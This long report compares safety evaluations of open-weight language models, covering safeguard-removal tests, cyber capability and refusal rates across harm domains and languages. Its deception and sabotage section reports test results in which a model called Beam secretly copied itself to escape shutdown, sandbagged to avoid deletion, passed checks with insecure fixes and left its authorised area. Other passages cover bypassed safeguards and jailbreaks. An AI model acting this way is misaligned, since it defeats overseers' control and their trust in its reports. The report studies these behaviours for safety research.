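A rough calculation shows why the gap grows with model size. Suppose that every model answers 5% of dangerous requests with safeguards and 95% without them. The smallest Llama's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52, a gap of about 0.5, and the largest's would rise from 0.04 to 0.81, a gap of about 0.77. With safeguards, the two models look almost equally safe, although the larger one has much more of the relevant knowledge.

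The formula may even understate the effect of size, because accuracy on a four-option test includes lucky guesses. Correcting for guessing lowers 55% accuracy to about 40%, and 85% to about 80%. The corrected score therefore doubles between the smallest and largest Llama, while raw accuracy rises by only about half.

Dombrowski and colleagues call their measure a proxy. WMDP questions are harmless, and a model that answers them well may do worse on a real request for help with a weapon. Removing safeguards can also damage a model in ways that WMDP doesn't measure. Depending on the method, scores on harmless trivia questions either fell by 10 to 30 percentage points or stayed about the same. The two model families are now old, so the pattern, which appeared in both, is more useful than the exact numbers.

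### How much detail developers give

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared what eight developers disclosed about their dangerous-capability tests. The table shows six of the developers' models.

| Model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (hosted) | Several named tests, with expert baselines and scores | Hacking puzzles, simulated networks and an outside assessment |
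| Grok 4 (hosted) | Four named benchmarks, with scores | Two named benchmarks |
| Llama 4 (open) | A statement that Meta ran tests | The areas tested and the general approach |
| DeepSeek R1 (open) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| GLM-4.6 (open) | A statement that the final safety tests used the released version | Not mentioned |
| Qwen3-Max (hosted) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

In its statement on weapons, Meta says it used expert-designed and other targeted evaluations to find out whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase malicious actors' ability to plan or carry out attacks with such weapons. That is the right question, but Meta names no test, gives no score and doesn't say what would count as a meaningful increase. On the five-level scale, this is a mention without a result.

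For an open-weight model, the most important missing detail is whether Meta weakened the safeguards before testing. Dombrowski and colleagues believe it did not. If they are right, the result would not apply to a retrained copy. Meta could have said so either way in one sentence without revealing anything hazardous.

The need to keep some details secret doesn't explain such a brief statement. For gpt-oss, OpenAI withheld the retrained weights and the finer details of the training but still described its tests, expert baselines and comparison models.

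The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades companies on risk assessment. OpenAI received a C+, Meta a D+, and Z.AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. The grades are averages of expert opinions and also cover matters such as rewards for reporting flaws, so they don't measure dangerous-capability tests alone. The index uses evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so it doesn't cover GLM-5.3.

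### Why Z.AI delayed the GLM-5.3 weights

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said it needed time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights.

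Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. The model card has a section on cyber capability, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German report on the release, reproduces the scores from that section.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (developing attacks on real flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 105 |
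| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 130 |

The model became somewhat better at finding flaws and much better at exploiting them, which is the more worrying skill. Z.AI calls the capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so the capability wasn't a complete surprise.

These scores are much more informative than Meta's statement about Llama 4, but they don't measure whether the new safeguards work. Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and Z.AI acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

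In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3's safeguards for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer. Simple techniques bypassed these safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, and its hosted models can keep defences that a downloaded model loses. But the GLM-5.3 weights are public, so others can repeat the test.

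The delay therefore probably did more for defenders than for the model's safety. Security partners had two weeks to look for flaws in important software with the model before attackers could download it. Other outside results came only after the release. CAISI, a US government testing centre, published its assessment on 17 September, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on tests by the company Irregular at the end of October.

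### What the November 2026 framework asks for

Z.AI and Concordia AI published their joint framework for open-weight models in November 2026. Tse and colleagues present the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice in it, which is unsurprising, since Z.AI made the model. They want developers of the most capable open models to do the following before release:

- Simulate attacks that modify the model, and measure the most dangerous abilities an attacker could bring out
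- Give auditors full access to the weights and the model's internal workings
- Test whether the safeguards survive the changes that users can make
- Compare the results with existing open and hosted models
- Repeat the affected tests after any material change to the model, its tools or the way people can get access to it

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. A green model is safe enough for full release, even accounting for modified versions. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers first. The developer suspends the release of a red model. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter capability limits than for a hosted model, since the developer can't undo the release.

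In Tse and colleagues' framework, the zone depends on an overall judgment, rather than a numerical score, of what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will use it and how well society could cope with the harm. That is reasonable for risks that are so hard to measure, but two developers with identical test results could choose different zones. The framework also leaves out the risk of losing control of AI systems, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk.

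### Whether small developers can afford these tests

Only one of the ten popular models in the survey by Casper and colleagues had a published modified-weights test, and cost may be part of the reason. In its threat model, OpenAI assumes a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Its tests also needed 19 scientists with PhDs to set the expert baseline for ProtocolQA and another 12 for TroubleshootingBench. Even OpenAI said it couldn't give every comparison model the same retraining. A university group or a small company could not do all this for each release.

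Tse and colleagues partly accept the objection. They ask for the most intensive testing only when an open model is more capable than the best closed models, and for simplified evaluation when it is much less capable. This seems right for most small developers, whose models rarely offer an attacker anything new.

Wallace and colleagues found that most of the biology model's improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, and that specialist training added little in cybersecurity. A developer who tests a version that no longer refuses, with ordinary tools attached, may therefore learn much of what OpenAI learned, for far less money. FAR.AI's software removes refusals from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single machine with eight high-end processors. It is less useful for the largest open models, such as the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, but a company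 that can train a model of that size can afford a more thorough test.

Small developers would still need good test questions. Public tests such as WMDP are free but measure only part of the danger, and some of the best biology tests are kept private because publishing them would be risky. Access to a shared testing service would probably help these developers more than a larger computing budget.

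## Harm domains with few or no published results

OpenAI's retraining tests and Z.AI's cyber scores cover a few severe risks. Published results are much more limited for many other harms, including some that already affect large numbers of people. The table shows the state of published results in early December 2026 and the main obstacle in each domain.

| Harm domain | What is published for open-weight models | Main obstacle |
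| --- | --- | --- |
| Child sexual exploitation | General statements without a score | The law for images, developers' choices for text |
| Suicide and self-harm | Refusal rates for 13 models | Good answers take clinical judgment to recognise |
| Emotional dependence | A risk heading, but no score in the newest release documents | The harm builds up over weeks |
| Terrorism | An outside pilot, and scores that include other violence | Few specialists write or grade the tests |
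| Fraud and stalking | Refusal rates for 13 models, with stalking inside wider categories | Developers merge them with other harms |
| Political persuasion and censorship | A ten-scenario test and outside studies | People disagree about what a good answer is |
| Deception and sabotage | Simulated audits | Realistic tests are hard to build |
| Harm to animals | Outside tests | Usage policies rarely raise it, and its status is disputed |

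### Refusal rates from one developer

The AI company Reflection introduced its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* gives refusal rates for Beam and 12 other open-weight models in 15 harm categories, including self-harm, fraud and coercive control.

Each category has 100 conversations written by people, 60 with a single user message and 40 with several. The requests range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, and about half of the conversations are adversarial. A judge model classifies each reply as an answer, a refusal or a "pivot", which means helping with something safer instead. Refusals and pivots both count as safe replies to a harmful request. The table shows how often eight of the models refused or pivoted.

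| Model | Self-harm | Fraud | Coercive control | Violence, including terrorism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam | 86.9% | 92.4% | 90.6% | 88.8% |
| Muse Glimmer | 88.3% | 90.5% | 88.2% | 84.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.3% | 84.9% | 81.7% | 82.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 77.0% | 83.0% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.6% | 81.1% | 80.9% | 72.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 76.2% | 75.8% | 83.3% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66.3% | 77.7% | 75.0% | 69.6% |
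| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 51.1% | 57.8% | 35.6% |

Small gaps in this table could be due to chance. Each category has 30 harmful single messages and at least 40 harmful turns in the longer conversations. With 70 requests, a score near 87% has a margin of error of about eight points. The 37-point gap between Beam and DeepSeek V4 Flash on self-harm is far too large to be due to chance.

Beam had an advantage on this test because Reflection used a very similar scoring rule to reward it during training and ran the test repeatedly while developing it. The differences among the other models are therefore more informative than Beam's lead. Beam's caution also extended to permissible requests in sensitive areas, of which it answered only 70.8%.

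Reflection counts any attempt to answer a harmful request as a failure, even if the model leaves out the dangerous details. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), an outside study of Google's open Gemma models, reports that counting every non-refusal as a success for the attacker overstated the rate of harmful answers by two to three times, and by more when the researchers reused attacks developed on a different model. So DeepSeek V4 Flash's 49.7% on self-harm doesn't mean that the other half of its replies were dangerous.

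### Child sexual exploitation

A chat model could write sexual text about children, help an adult groom a child, or advise on hiding abuse. Image generators can also make illegal images of children, but many instruction models produce only text. Gemma 4, for example, accepts images but replies in text.

Usable text tests exist for child sexual exploitation. It is one of AILuminate's 12 hazards, with 1,000 prompts in the official set. Reflection tested Beam on grooming, sextortion and the sexualisation of minors, using prompts that child-safety experts helped to develop. It also sensibly included harmless conversations, such as a victim disclosing abuse or a parent asking how to recognise grooming, because a model that turns a victim away also causes harm.

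However, Reflection published no score for these tests. Beam scored 87.5% in the "child safety" category, which covers only non-sexual harms, such as abusive discipline and isolating a child.

Google reports slightly more than Reflection on this subject, but gives no number. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemma 4 31B* lists child sexual abuse material first among the content that Google's policies aim to prevent. Google tested the model without safety filters, which is the right choice for open weights, and reports "minimal policy violations". The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) uses the same phrase. Readers can't tell whether "minimal" means one violation in a hundred or one in a million, or whether any of the violations concerned children.

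The law doesn't explain these missing text scores very well, since both companies ran tests and could have published a percentage without the prompts. It explains the lack of image tests much better.

In the UK, making or possessing AI-generated abuse images is illegal, so a tester who gets a model to produce one could be committing a crime. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test for such images. The same problem affects tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent.

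The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, should eventually remove this obstacle. It lets ministers create a defence for approved testers. Parliament must first approve regulations that set out the defence, and ministers must then authorise particular testers, on whom they can impose conditions. In its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Ministers do not appear to have made the regulations yet, so authorised testing may not have begun.

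The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for that purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* marks the offence as not yet in force. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, says only some provisions took effect on 29 June.

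Once in force, the offence will particularly affect modified-weights tests. A tester who retrained an image model to see the worst it could produce would be adapting it for the use that the Act forbids. The Act has a defence for work done to prevent or investigate crime, but the tester would have to prove it in court. Text tests also carry some legal risk, because UK law forbids possessing written guidance on how to abuse children, and a successful attack on a chat model could produce it.

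Even a complete set of refusal tests would miss many harms to children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 child-related AI incidents and argues that benchmarks do not predict problems that depend on the setting, such as a school or a youth transport service. It recommends assessments for those settings and incident reports that record the child's age band and whether the child was using the system. A child shown in an AI-generated picture, for example, may never have used the model that made it.

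### Suicide, self-harm and emotional dependence

Reflection's self-harm category covers suicide, self-injury and disordered eating. Of the 15 categories, gpt-oss-120b performed worst on this one, refusing or redirecting 72.3% of the harmful requests, compared with 95.0% for hate speech and harassment.

In this domain, whether a model refuses is a poor measure of how well it answers. If someone asks which of two methods is less painful, a model could only decline, or it could decline, respond to the person's distress and explain how to reach a crisis line. The second reply is better, but Reflection's scoring treats both as equally safe.

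Ordinary graders would have difficulty separating refusals from pivots. Reflection had three people label each of 600 replies, and they agreed only moderately (0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Agreement rose to 0.8 when Reflection merged the two categories, so the graders had the most trouble with this distinction, which is the one that matters most to a suicidal user. Clinicians might do better, though they cost more and would have to agree on what a good reply contains. Yu and colleagues' small benchmark for teenagers, which takes its severity scale from clinical practice, is closer to what this domain needs.

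Emotional dependence, in which someone comes to rely on a chatbot in place of friends, family or professional help, is harder to test. NIST's list of risk areas includes people's relationships with AI systems, but none of Reflection's 15 categories covers dependence, and Google's list for Gemma 4 doesn't include it either.

Users can become emotionally dependent on a model even if no single reply is harmful. "I'm always here for you" may comfort one lonely person and keep another from calling a friend. Refusal rates can't measure this problem because there is no request the model should refuse. Testers could simulate long conversations and check whether the model encourages users to see other people, respects their wish to leave and avoids claiming to need them. These tests would measure only the model's behaviour. To measure its effect on users, researchers would have to give volunteers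 different versions of a model, follow them for weeks and compare their loneliness and social contact.

Even a good study of the original open-weight model might not apply to the product people use, because a company can download the weights, fine-tune the model on romantic dialogue and instruct it to act as a devoted partner.

### Terrorism

The main danger is that a model helps terrorists prepare an attack, but it could also help them produce propaganda, recruit members, raise money and avoid detection. Developers' tests for help with biological and chemical weapons cover only a small part of this. Reflection includes terrorism and extremist recruitment in a broader category with assault, torture and threats, and doesn't report a separate score for them.

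Tech Against Terrorism has built the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. Adam Hadley, who directs the programme, described its first run in the journal CTC Sentinel (2026). The organisation lists 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 of which had open weights. Graders assessed nearly 2,500 responses.

Each prompt was a single question with no jailbreak or follow-up. The testers wrote versions that stated a harmful purpose, a benign purpose such as research, or no purpose. They also searched the web on the same subjects to check whether the model gave more help than a competent person could find in a similar time. This comparison is a strength because a refusal rate doesn't show whether an answer adds anything to public information.

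The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15% of responses, they warned about the danger and then supplied the content, which an inaccurate judge model might well count as a refusal. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would provide. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research, with the technical content unchanged, raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

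The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Hadley suspects that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected. This seems plausible, and it is a good reason to have terrorism specialists write the prompts.

Hadley calls all the figures lower bounds because real users can try again. But the 27 models include two community-made versions with their safeguards deliberately removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, those two raised the overall share of requests not fully refused by about four points. The sample is also too small for a precise ranking, since with about 92 responses per model, a refusal rate could easily be ten points too high or too low. Claude, a hosted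 model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, came out safest, but models with similar results could change order in a larger run.

The pilot doesn't support a simple division between safe hosted models and unsafe open ones. Hadley wants developers to try removing their own models' safeguards before release. He writes in CTC Sentinel that, to his organisation's knowledge, no developer has published such a test for a major open-weight release. He overlooks OpenAI's retraining tests of gpt-oss, although these covered only biology and cyberattacks.

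The gap in terrorism testing persists partly because few people have the expertise to write realistic prompts and judge the answers. Hadley adds that AI safety researchers and terrorism specialists have little contact, and that funders favour work on more speculative catastrophes. Hadley runs an organisation that would benefit if priorities changed, but the lack of separate terrorism scores in the release documents supports the basic complaint.

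### Fraud and stalking

Fraud includes scam scripts, forged documents and impersonation. The gpt-oss card has no separate result for it, but Reflection's table now lists a score of 84.9% for gpt-oss-120b. Beam scored 92.4%, its second-best result among the 15 categories. Fraud therefore has a published score based on both plain and adversarial prompts.

Stalking is less visible in the results because Reflection groups it with other harms. Its coercive-control category includes secret surveillance alongside threats, isolation and control of a partner's money, while its privacy category covers exposing personal information that could put someone at risk. A model could handle threats well and still explain how to hide a tracker in a car, and neither score would show it. The combined scores do differ between models. GLM-5.2 refused or redirected 62.1% of harmful requests about coercive control,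 and its successor GLM-5.3 did so for 83.3%. On fraud, the improvement was only five points, within the margin of error.

Reflection also commissioned Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, to attack Beam with an automated program that made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Forty scenarios covered fraud, privacy violations, suicide and ten other kinds of misuse, or about three per kind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says attempts rarely succeeded, but the program still found a working attack in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry. The second result is the relevant one for a persistent fraudster, but about three scenarios are too few to say much about fraud itself.

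Harmful requests in this domain often look ordinary. A fake invoice resembles a real one, and a question about locating a phone could come from its owner or from an abusive former partner. Testers must either include enough context to make the purpose clear or accept that some answers will be wrong only for some users. Specialists in domestic abuse would help with cases like the phone question.

The main problem with fraud testing is that developers merge the results with those for other harms. Company policies commonly forbid fraud, and most tests for it are legal and not held back by a shortage of experts.

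### Political persuasion and state censorship

Political persuasion becomes a safety problem when someone uses a model to deceive or manipulate people on a large scale. Gray Swan's tests of Beam included ten scenarios on controversial political and historical subjects. In each, the attack program tried to obtain manipulative content for a false or harmful narrative. The marking scheme had four or five criteria, including whether the manipulation was subtle enough to escape a critical reader's notice.

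This is a developer-published result from an outside tester, which is more than most open-weight models have. But it measures whether Beam will write propaganda, not whether the propaganda would change anyone's mind. Testing that requires experiments in which people report their views before and after reading the model's text, ideally with a comparison group that reads text written by people. A single persuasive message also differs from a campaign that sends thousands of tailored ones.

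The outside red-teaming study, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, reports that attacks on Gemma 4 succeeded 52.8% of the time on misinformation, compared with 12.3% overall and almost never in four other categories. The overall rate for Gemma 3 was 33.7%.

That result could be consistent with Google's report of "minimal policy violations". The model card's list of prohibited content covers child abuse, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment, but not misinformation. If Google wrote its prompts from that list, the model could pass almost every test and still write false stories on request.

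Safety evaluations usually score a refusal as safe, but state censorship is a harm in which the model refuses to discuss a subject a government dislikes or repeats the official version as fact. Reflection's 15 categories don't include censorship, and the most detailed results for DeepSeek and Kimi models come from third parties.

A test for censorship needs paired questions, such as one about a protest in China and a similar one about a protest elsewhere, so that a generally cautious model doesn't look censored. It also needs graders who know the disputed history. Even then, developers may not want to publish the results. A Chinese company could get in trouble at home if its model answers freely, and a Western one could face accusations of bias whatever its model says about abortion or immigration. Better benchmark design can only partly remove this political obstacle.

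### Deception and sabotage by the model

The previous domains mostly concern people who misuse a model. A model can also mislead its user, hide mistakes or weaken the controls on its behaviour without being asked. Prompts based on usage policies tend not to cover these cases.

Reflection does report results from 16 simulated work tasks, which it gave to Beam and several other models. Each task included an unnecessary opportunity to escape some form of control. A frontier model simulated all the tools and services, then graded the tested model's conduct from 1 to 10. Reflection ran each scenario 20 times, discarded invalid runs and those in which the model seemed to recognise a test, and counted a grade of 7 or more as a violation.

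| Behaviour | Scenarios | Beam's violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resisting shutdown | 3 | 0 |
| Weakening oversight | 6 | 0 |
| Tampering with an evaluation | 4 | 0.1 |
| Continuing to run without permission | 3 | 0.3 |

All the violations behind the last figure came from one of the three scenarios, in which Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job. It began copying itself to an outside workspace so that a copy could finish, and told nobody. If Reflection discarded no runs, a rate of 0.3 across 60 audits means that Beam did this in about 18 of the 20 runs of that scenario.

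Reflection calls the rates low and says Beam was trying to complete its task, not to preserve itself. That motive is somewhat reassuring, but Beam usually acknowledged beforehand that the export was not allowed. Averaging over three scenarios makes the behaviour look occasional, when it was close to routine in one situation.

The results of zero need similarly careful interpretation. Several other models never copied themselves in that scenario, but only because they didn't notice that the shutdown would interrupt their work, which a more capable model might notice. Also, 20 runs of the same scenario are much weaker evidence than 20 different scenarios.

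The *Beam Model Technical Report* also tests for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly to hide an ability. Reflection told models that advanced knowledge would lead to their deletion, then asked them questions. A second model that read Beam's reasoning detected its sandbagging with high accuracy. GLM-5.3-Flash has no score because it sandbagged too rarely to measure. Beam's good score therefore shows that its sandbagging was easy to detect, not that it was rare. GLM-5.3-Flash did better on the more basic measure of how often a model sandbags.

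Gray Swan tested whether Beam would take harmful shortcuts to complete tasks. Beam never leaked credentials in the relevant tests, but in 6 of 44 runs it adopted an insecure fix that passed the required checks. It also left the authorised area of a hacking exercise in four of five runs when there was no other way to finish. Five runs is a very small sample, but four violations in five are hard to dismiss as rare accidents.

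This domain has few published results mainly because realistic tests are hard to make. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. To look for signs of this, Reflection compared how often Beam mentioned being tested during evaluations and in response to ordinary user prompts, and found similar rates except on jailbreaks. But Reflection acknowledges that a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Reflection is now having Beam run a vending business in its New York office, with spending limits and human approval for bank transfers. Real deployments like this one are slower and harder to repeat, but less artificial.

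### Harm to animals

A model could explain how to poison a neighbour's dog, recommend a cruel farming method or book a holiday activity that mistreats animals. AnimalHarmBench, now called ANIMA, tests how models reason about such subjects. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) describes a version with two possible answers to each question, where one supports a conclusion in favour of animals and the other acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion, for example that it is a matter of individual choice or that the downsides are acceptable.

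The two answers share most of their vocabulary, so a model has to favour one position over the other to do well, and having read many texts about animal welfare isn't enough. The questions cover ten areas: factory farming, fishing, laboratory research, animal sentience and ethics, policy, slaughter, wild animals, wildlife management, companion animals and supply chains. This version needs no judge model, but scoring it this way assumes that the pro-animal conclusion is right.

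*Speciesism in AI* (2025) takes a similar approach with moral labels. It introduces 1,003 statements about 44 species, more than half of them about animals kept for meat, and asks models to label each one morally wrong or acceptable. One statement praises the durability of buffalo-hide boots. Many people would find this acceptable, so a model that labels it acceptable isn't clearly unsafe.

The most detailed results for recent open-weight models come from a test of the actions models take. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the tools of a travel agent and asked them to book activities. One of the 13 scenarios is a request for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, where the options include a bullfight and a flamenco show. Varying the prices, ratings and order of the options gives 52 prompts, and each model answered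 every prompt three times. A program checks which ticket the model bought, so the test doesn't use a judge model.

An agent choosing at random would avoid the harmful activities 65% of the time. GLM-5.2 avoided them 19% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 21%. The best result was 64.7%, from the hosted model Claude Opus 4.8. Every model improved when the instructions described the travel company as one that cares about people, animals and places. GLM-5.2 gained at least 69 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rose to only 69%.

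The comparison with random choice makes the models look worse than they are. Brazilek and colleagues wrote the harmful option to match the user's request best, so an agent with no view about animals would choose it for its relevance. They acknowledge this, and that they classified the activities themselves without independent experts. Results ranged from 1% for a marine park in Orlando to 83% for swimming with dolphins in Hawaii. Models tended to avoid activities whose welfare problems had received more publicity, so they may have learned which activities are controversial rather than a general concern for animals.

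There is a good case for treating harm to animals as a safety domain. Many animals can suffer, farming and fishing affect enormous numbers of them, and AI agents may soon make purchasing decisions on a large scale. Animals also can't complain about an AI product or stop using it. Some harm to animals is uncontroversially wrong, such as cruelty to pets, which is a crime in many countries. Brazilek and colleagues add that the EU's Code of Practice identifies non-human welfare as a systemic risk, although it isn't one of the code's four named risks.

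The objection is that most of these tests measure agreement with a contested moral view. Eating meat, riding horses and visiting a marine park are legal in most places, and it may not be the model's place to overrule a user who asks for a bullfight. A developer who optimised for these scores might produce a model that lectures people about eating meat. Adding the results to an overall safety score would also make that score harder to interpret, because people who agree about fraud and weapons could disagree about whether the model had become safer.

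It is probably best to treat illegal cruelty to animals separately from lawful but disputed treatment of them. Requests for help with illegal cruelty belong in ordinary refusal tests, with their own score. Results on lawful but disputed treatment are also worth publishing, but as a description of the model's values. Neither Reflection's categories nor the Gemma 4 list includes even illegal cruelty, and moral disagreement is a weak reason for leaving it out.

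### Harms that prompts cannot measure

Some effects of open-weight models can't be seen in the models' answers. Testing can show that a model can draft a contract, but not whether law firms then hire fewer trainees. To find out, researchers would need data on jobs, pay and hours by occupation from before and after firms adopted the technology, and would need to compare the affected occupations with similar but less affected ones. For open-weight models, they would also need to survey employers, because no developer has a record of who uses the weights.

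Measuring energy use requires meter readings and hardware records. Reflection, for example, states that it used about 10,500 processors for four weeks in one stage of Beam's training, or about 7 million processor-hours. If each processor drew 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, that stage would have used around 10.6 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The power figure is an assumption that a developer could replace with a measurement. Electricity use after release is much harder to estimate because people run the model on machines the developer never sees. Hosting companies could report energy per million tokens, which would at least allow estimates for the largest services.

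Concentration of power is the hardest of these effects to measure, and open weights could increase or reduce it. Reflection argues that they spread the benefits of AI among many people instead of a few. Hadley warns that they also help small violent groups compete with much larger organisations, including states. Refusal rates can't show whether either claim is true. Better evidence would include who owns the computers that run the models, how many firms could switch to another supplier, and which governments and companies can afford to retrain the largest models. Download counts would not be enough, because a few hosting companies might run most of the copies that people use.

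## Other languages, long conversations and tool use

A model can have a good published score for a harm domain and still be untested in the settings where people use it. Most of the refusal tests described so far are in English, and many consist of single questions. People also use open-weight models in other languages, in long conversations, and with tools that send messages or move money, and any of these can change whether a model refuses.

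### Why refusal may not carry over to another language

Developers do most of their safety training in English. If a model complies with a harmful request written in Yoruba, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it but not refused.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested these explanations on three older open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They grouped 23 languages by how much web text exists in each. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most text, 78.9% in the middle seven, and 43.9% in the six with the least (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). In those six languages, Gemma refused 70.3% and Qwen 28.8%.

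The researchers then looked at the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it reads a prompt. Using prompts in the ten best-represented languages, they calculated:

harmfulness direction = average activations for harmful prompts − average activations for harmless prompts

A harmfulness score measures how far a new prompt's activations point in this direction. The score separated harmful prompts from harmless ones fairly well even in the six rarest languages, so the models had usually detected the harm. But harmful prompts scored lower in those languages, and fewer reached the range in which the models normally refuse. When the researchers strengthened the signal, the models refused many more requests, though not all. Weak detection therefore probably explains some failures, but not most.

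A low refusal rate in a rare language may overstate the danger, because the model may also be less able to help in that language. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives general knowledge scores for the gpt-oss models in 14 languages. At the medium reasoning setting, gpt-oss-20b answers 79.7% of the questions correctly in Spanish and 45.8% in Yoruba.

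### A test in 60 languages

Translating a harmful prompt is harder than it sounds, since a model asked to translate one may refuse. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoided this by removing the harmful words from each prompt, translating the harmless frame that remained, and filling the gaps in the new language. They made three kinds of prompt this way:

- Translated prompts, with general harmful terms in the gaps
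- Localised prompts, with real local groups, events or institutions
- Harmless prompts, with innocent terms in the same frame

The evaluation is based on 200 HarmBench requests, with versions in 60 languages. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each model answered unsafely and the share of harmless prompts that it refused.

| Model | Original English | Translated | Localised | Harmless prompts refused |
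| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B (first version) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B (first version) | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

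Olmo's results give the clearest reason not to test only in English. The model failed on none of the 200 English prompts, so its true failure rate on similar prompts is probably below 1.5%, but it failed on 13.7% of the translated ones. Some of that increase may come from the new wording rather than the new language, because the researchers also paraphrased the prompts and changed the harmful terms.

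Llama and Gemma both failed most often on the original English prompts. On a second set of 500 requests, however, Gemma failed on 0.8% of the English prompts and 3.2% of the translated ones. The effect of translation therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model.

Localised prompts were usually no more effective than translated ones at getting unsafe answers, but they often worked on different requests, so a test that only translates English prompts would miss some failures. Adding a jailbreak made a much bigger difference for some models. Apertus 1.5 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.8% of the localised prompts without a jailbreak and 24.6% with one.

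The refusal figures for harmless prompts are probably too high, since human reviewers agreed only 65% of the time that a prompt was harmless. The judge model was related to gpt-oss-20b, which could have skewed the results in that model's favour. However, two judges from another model family gave the same overall pattern on a sample of 5,000 answers.

More safety training can reduce the language gap, even in languages missing from the training data. After Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on their data, the attack success rate on the multilingual HarmBench prompts fell from 21.5% to 4.3%. However, the model also refused 28.4% of the harmless prompts, up from 2.7%. A second stage of training reduced that rate to 19.8%.

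### Which results by language developers publish

All three researchers work at ETH Zurich, which co-develops Apertus, so at least one developer has published attack success rates by language for its own open-weight model. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss in 14 languages measure knowledge rather than refusal. It is unclear how many other open-weight developers publish refusal results by language.

A score labelled "multilingual safety" may measure how well a model recognises unsafe text rather than how safely it responds. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives Alibaba's Qwen3-VL a multilingual score of 64% across 18 languages. For this score, the model judged whether prompts and replies were safe, as a content moderator would. A model could do this well and still answer harmful requests itself.

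Government institutes from eight countries and the EU tested two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with prompts in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human graders generally found the models slightly less safe in other languages than in English, with gaps of up to about 10 to 15%.

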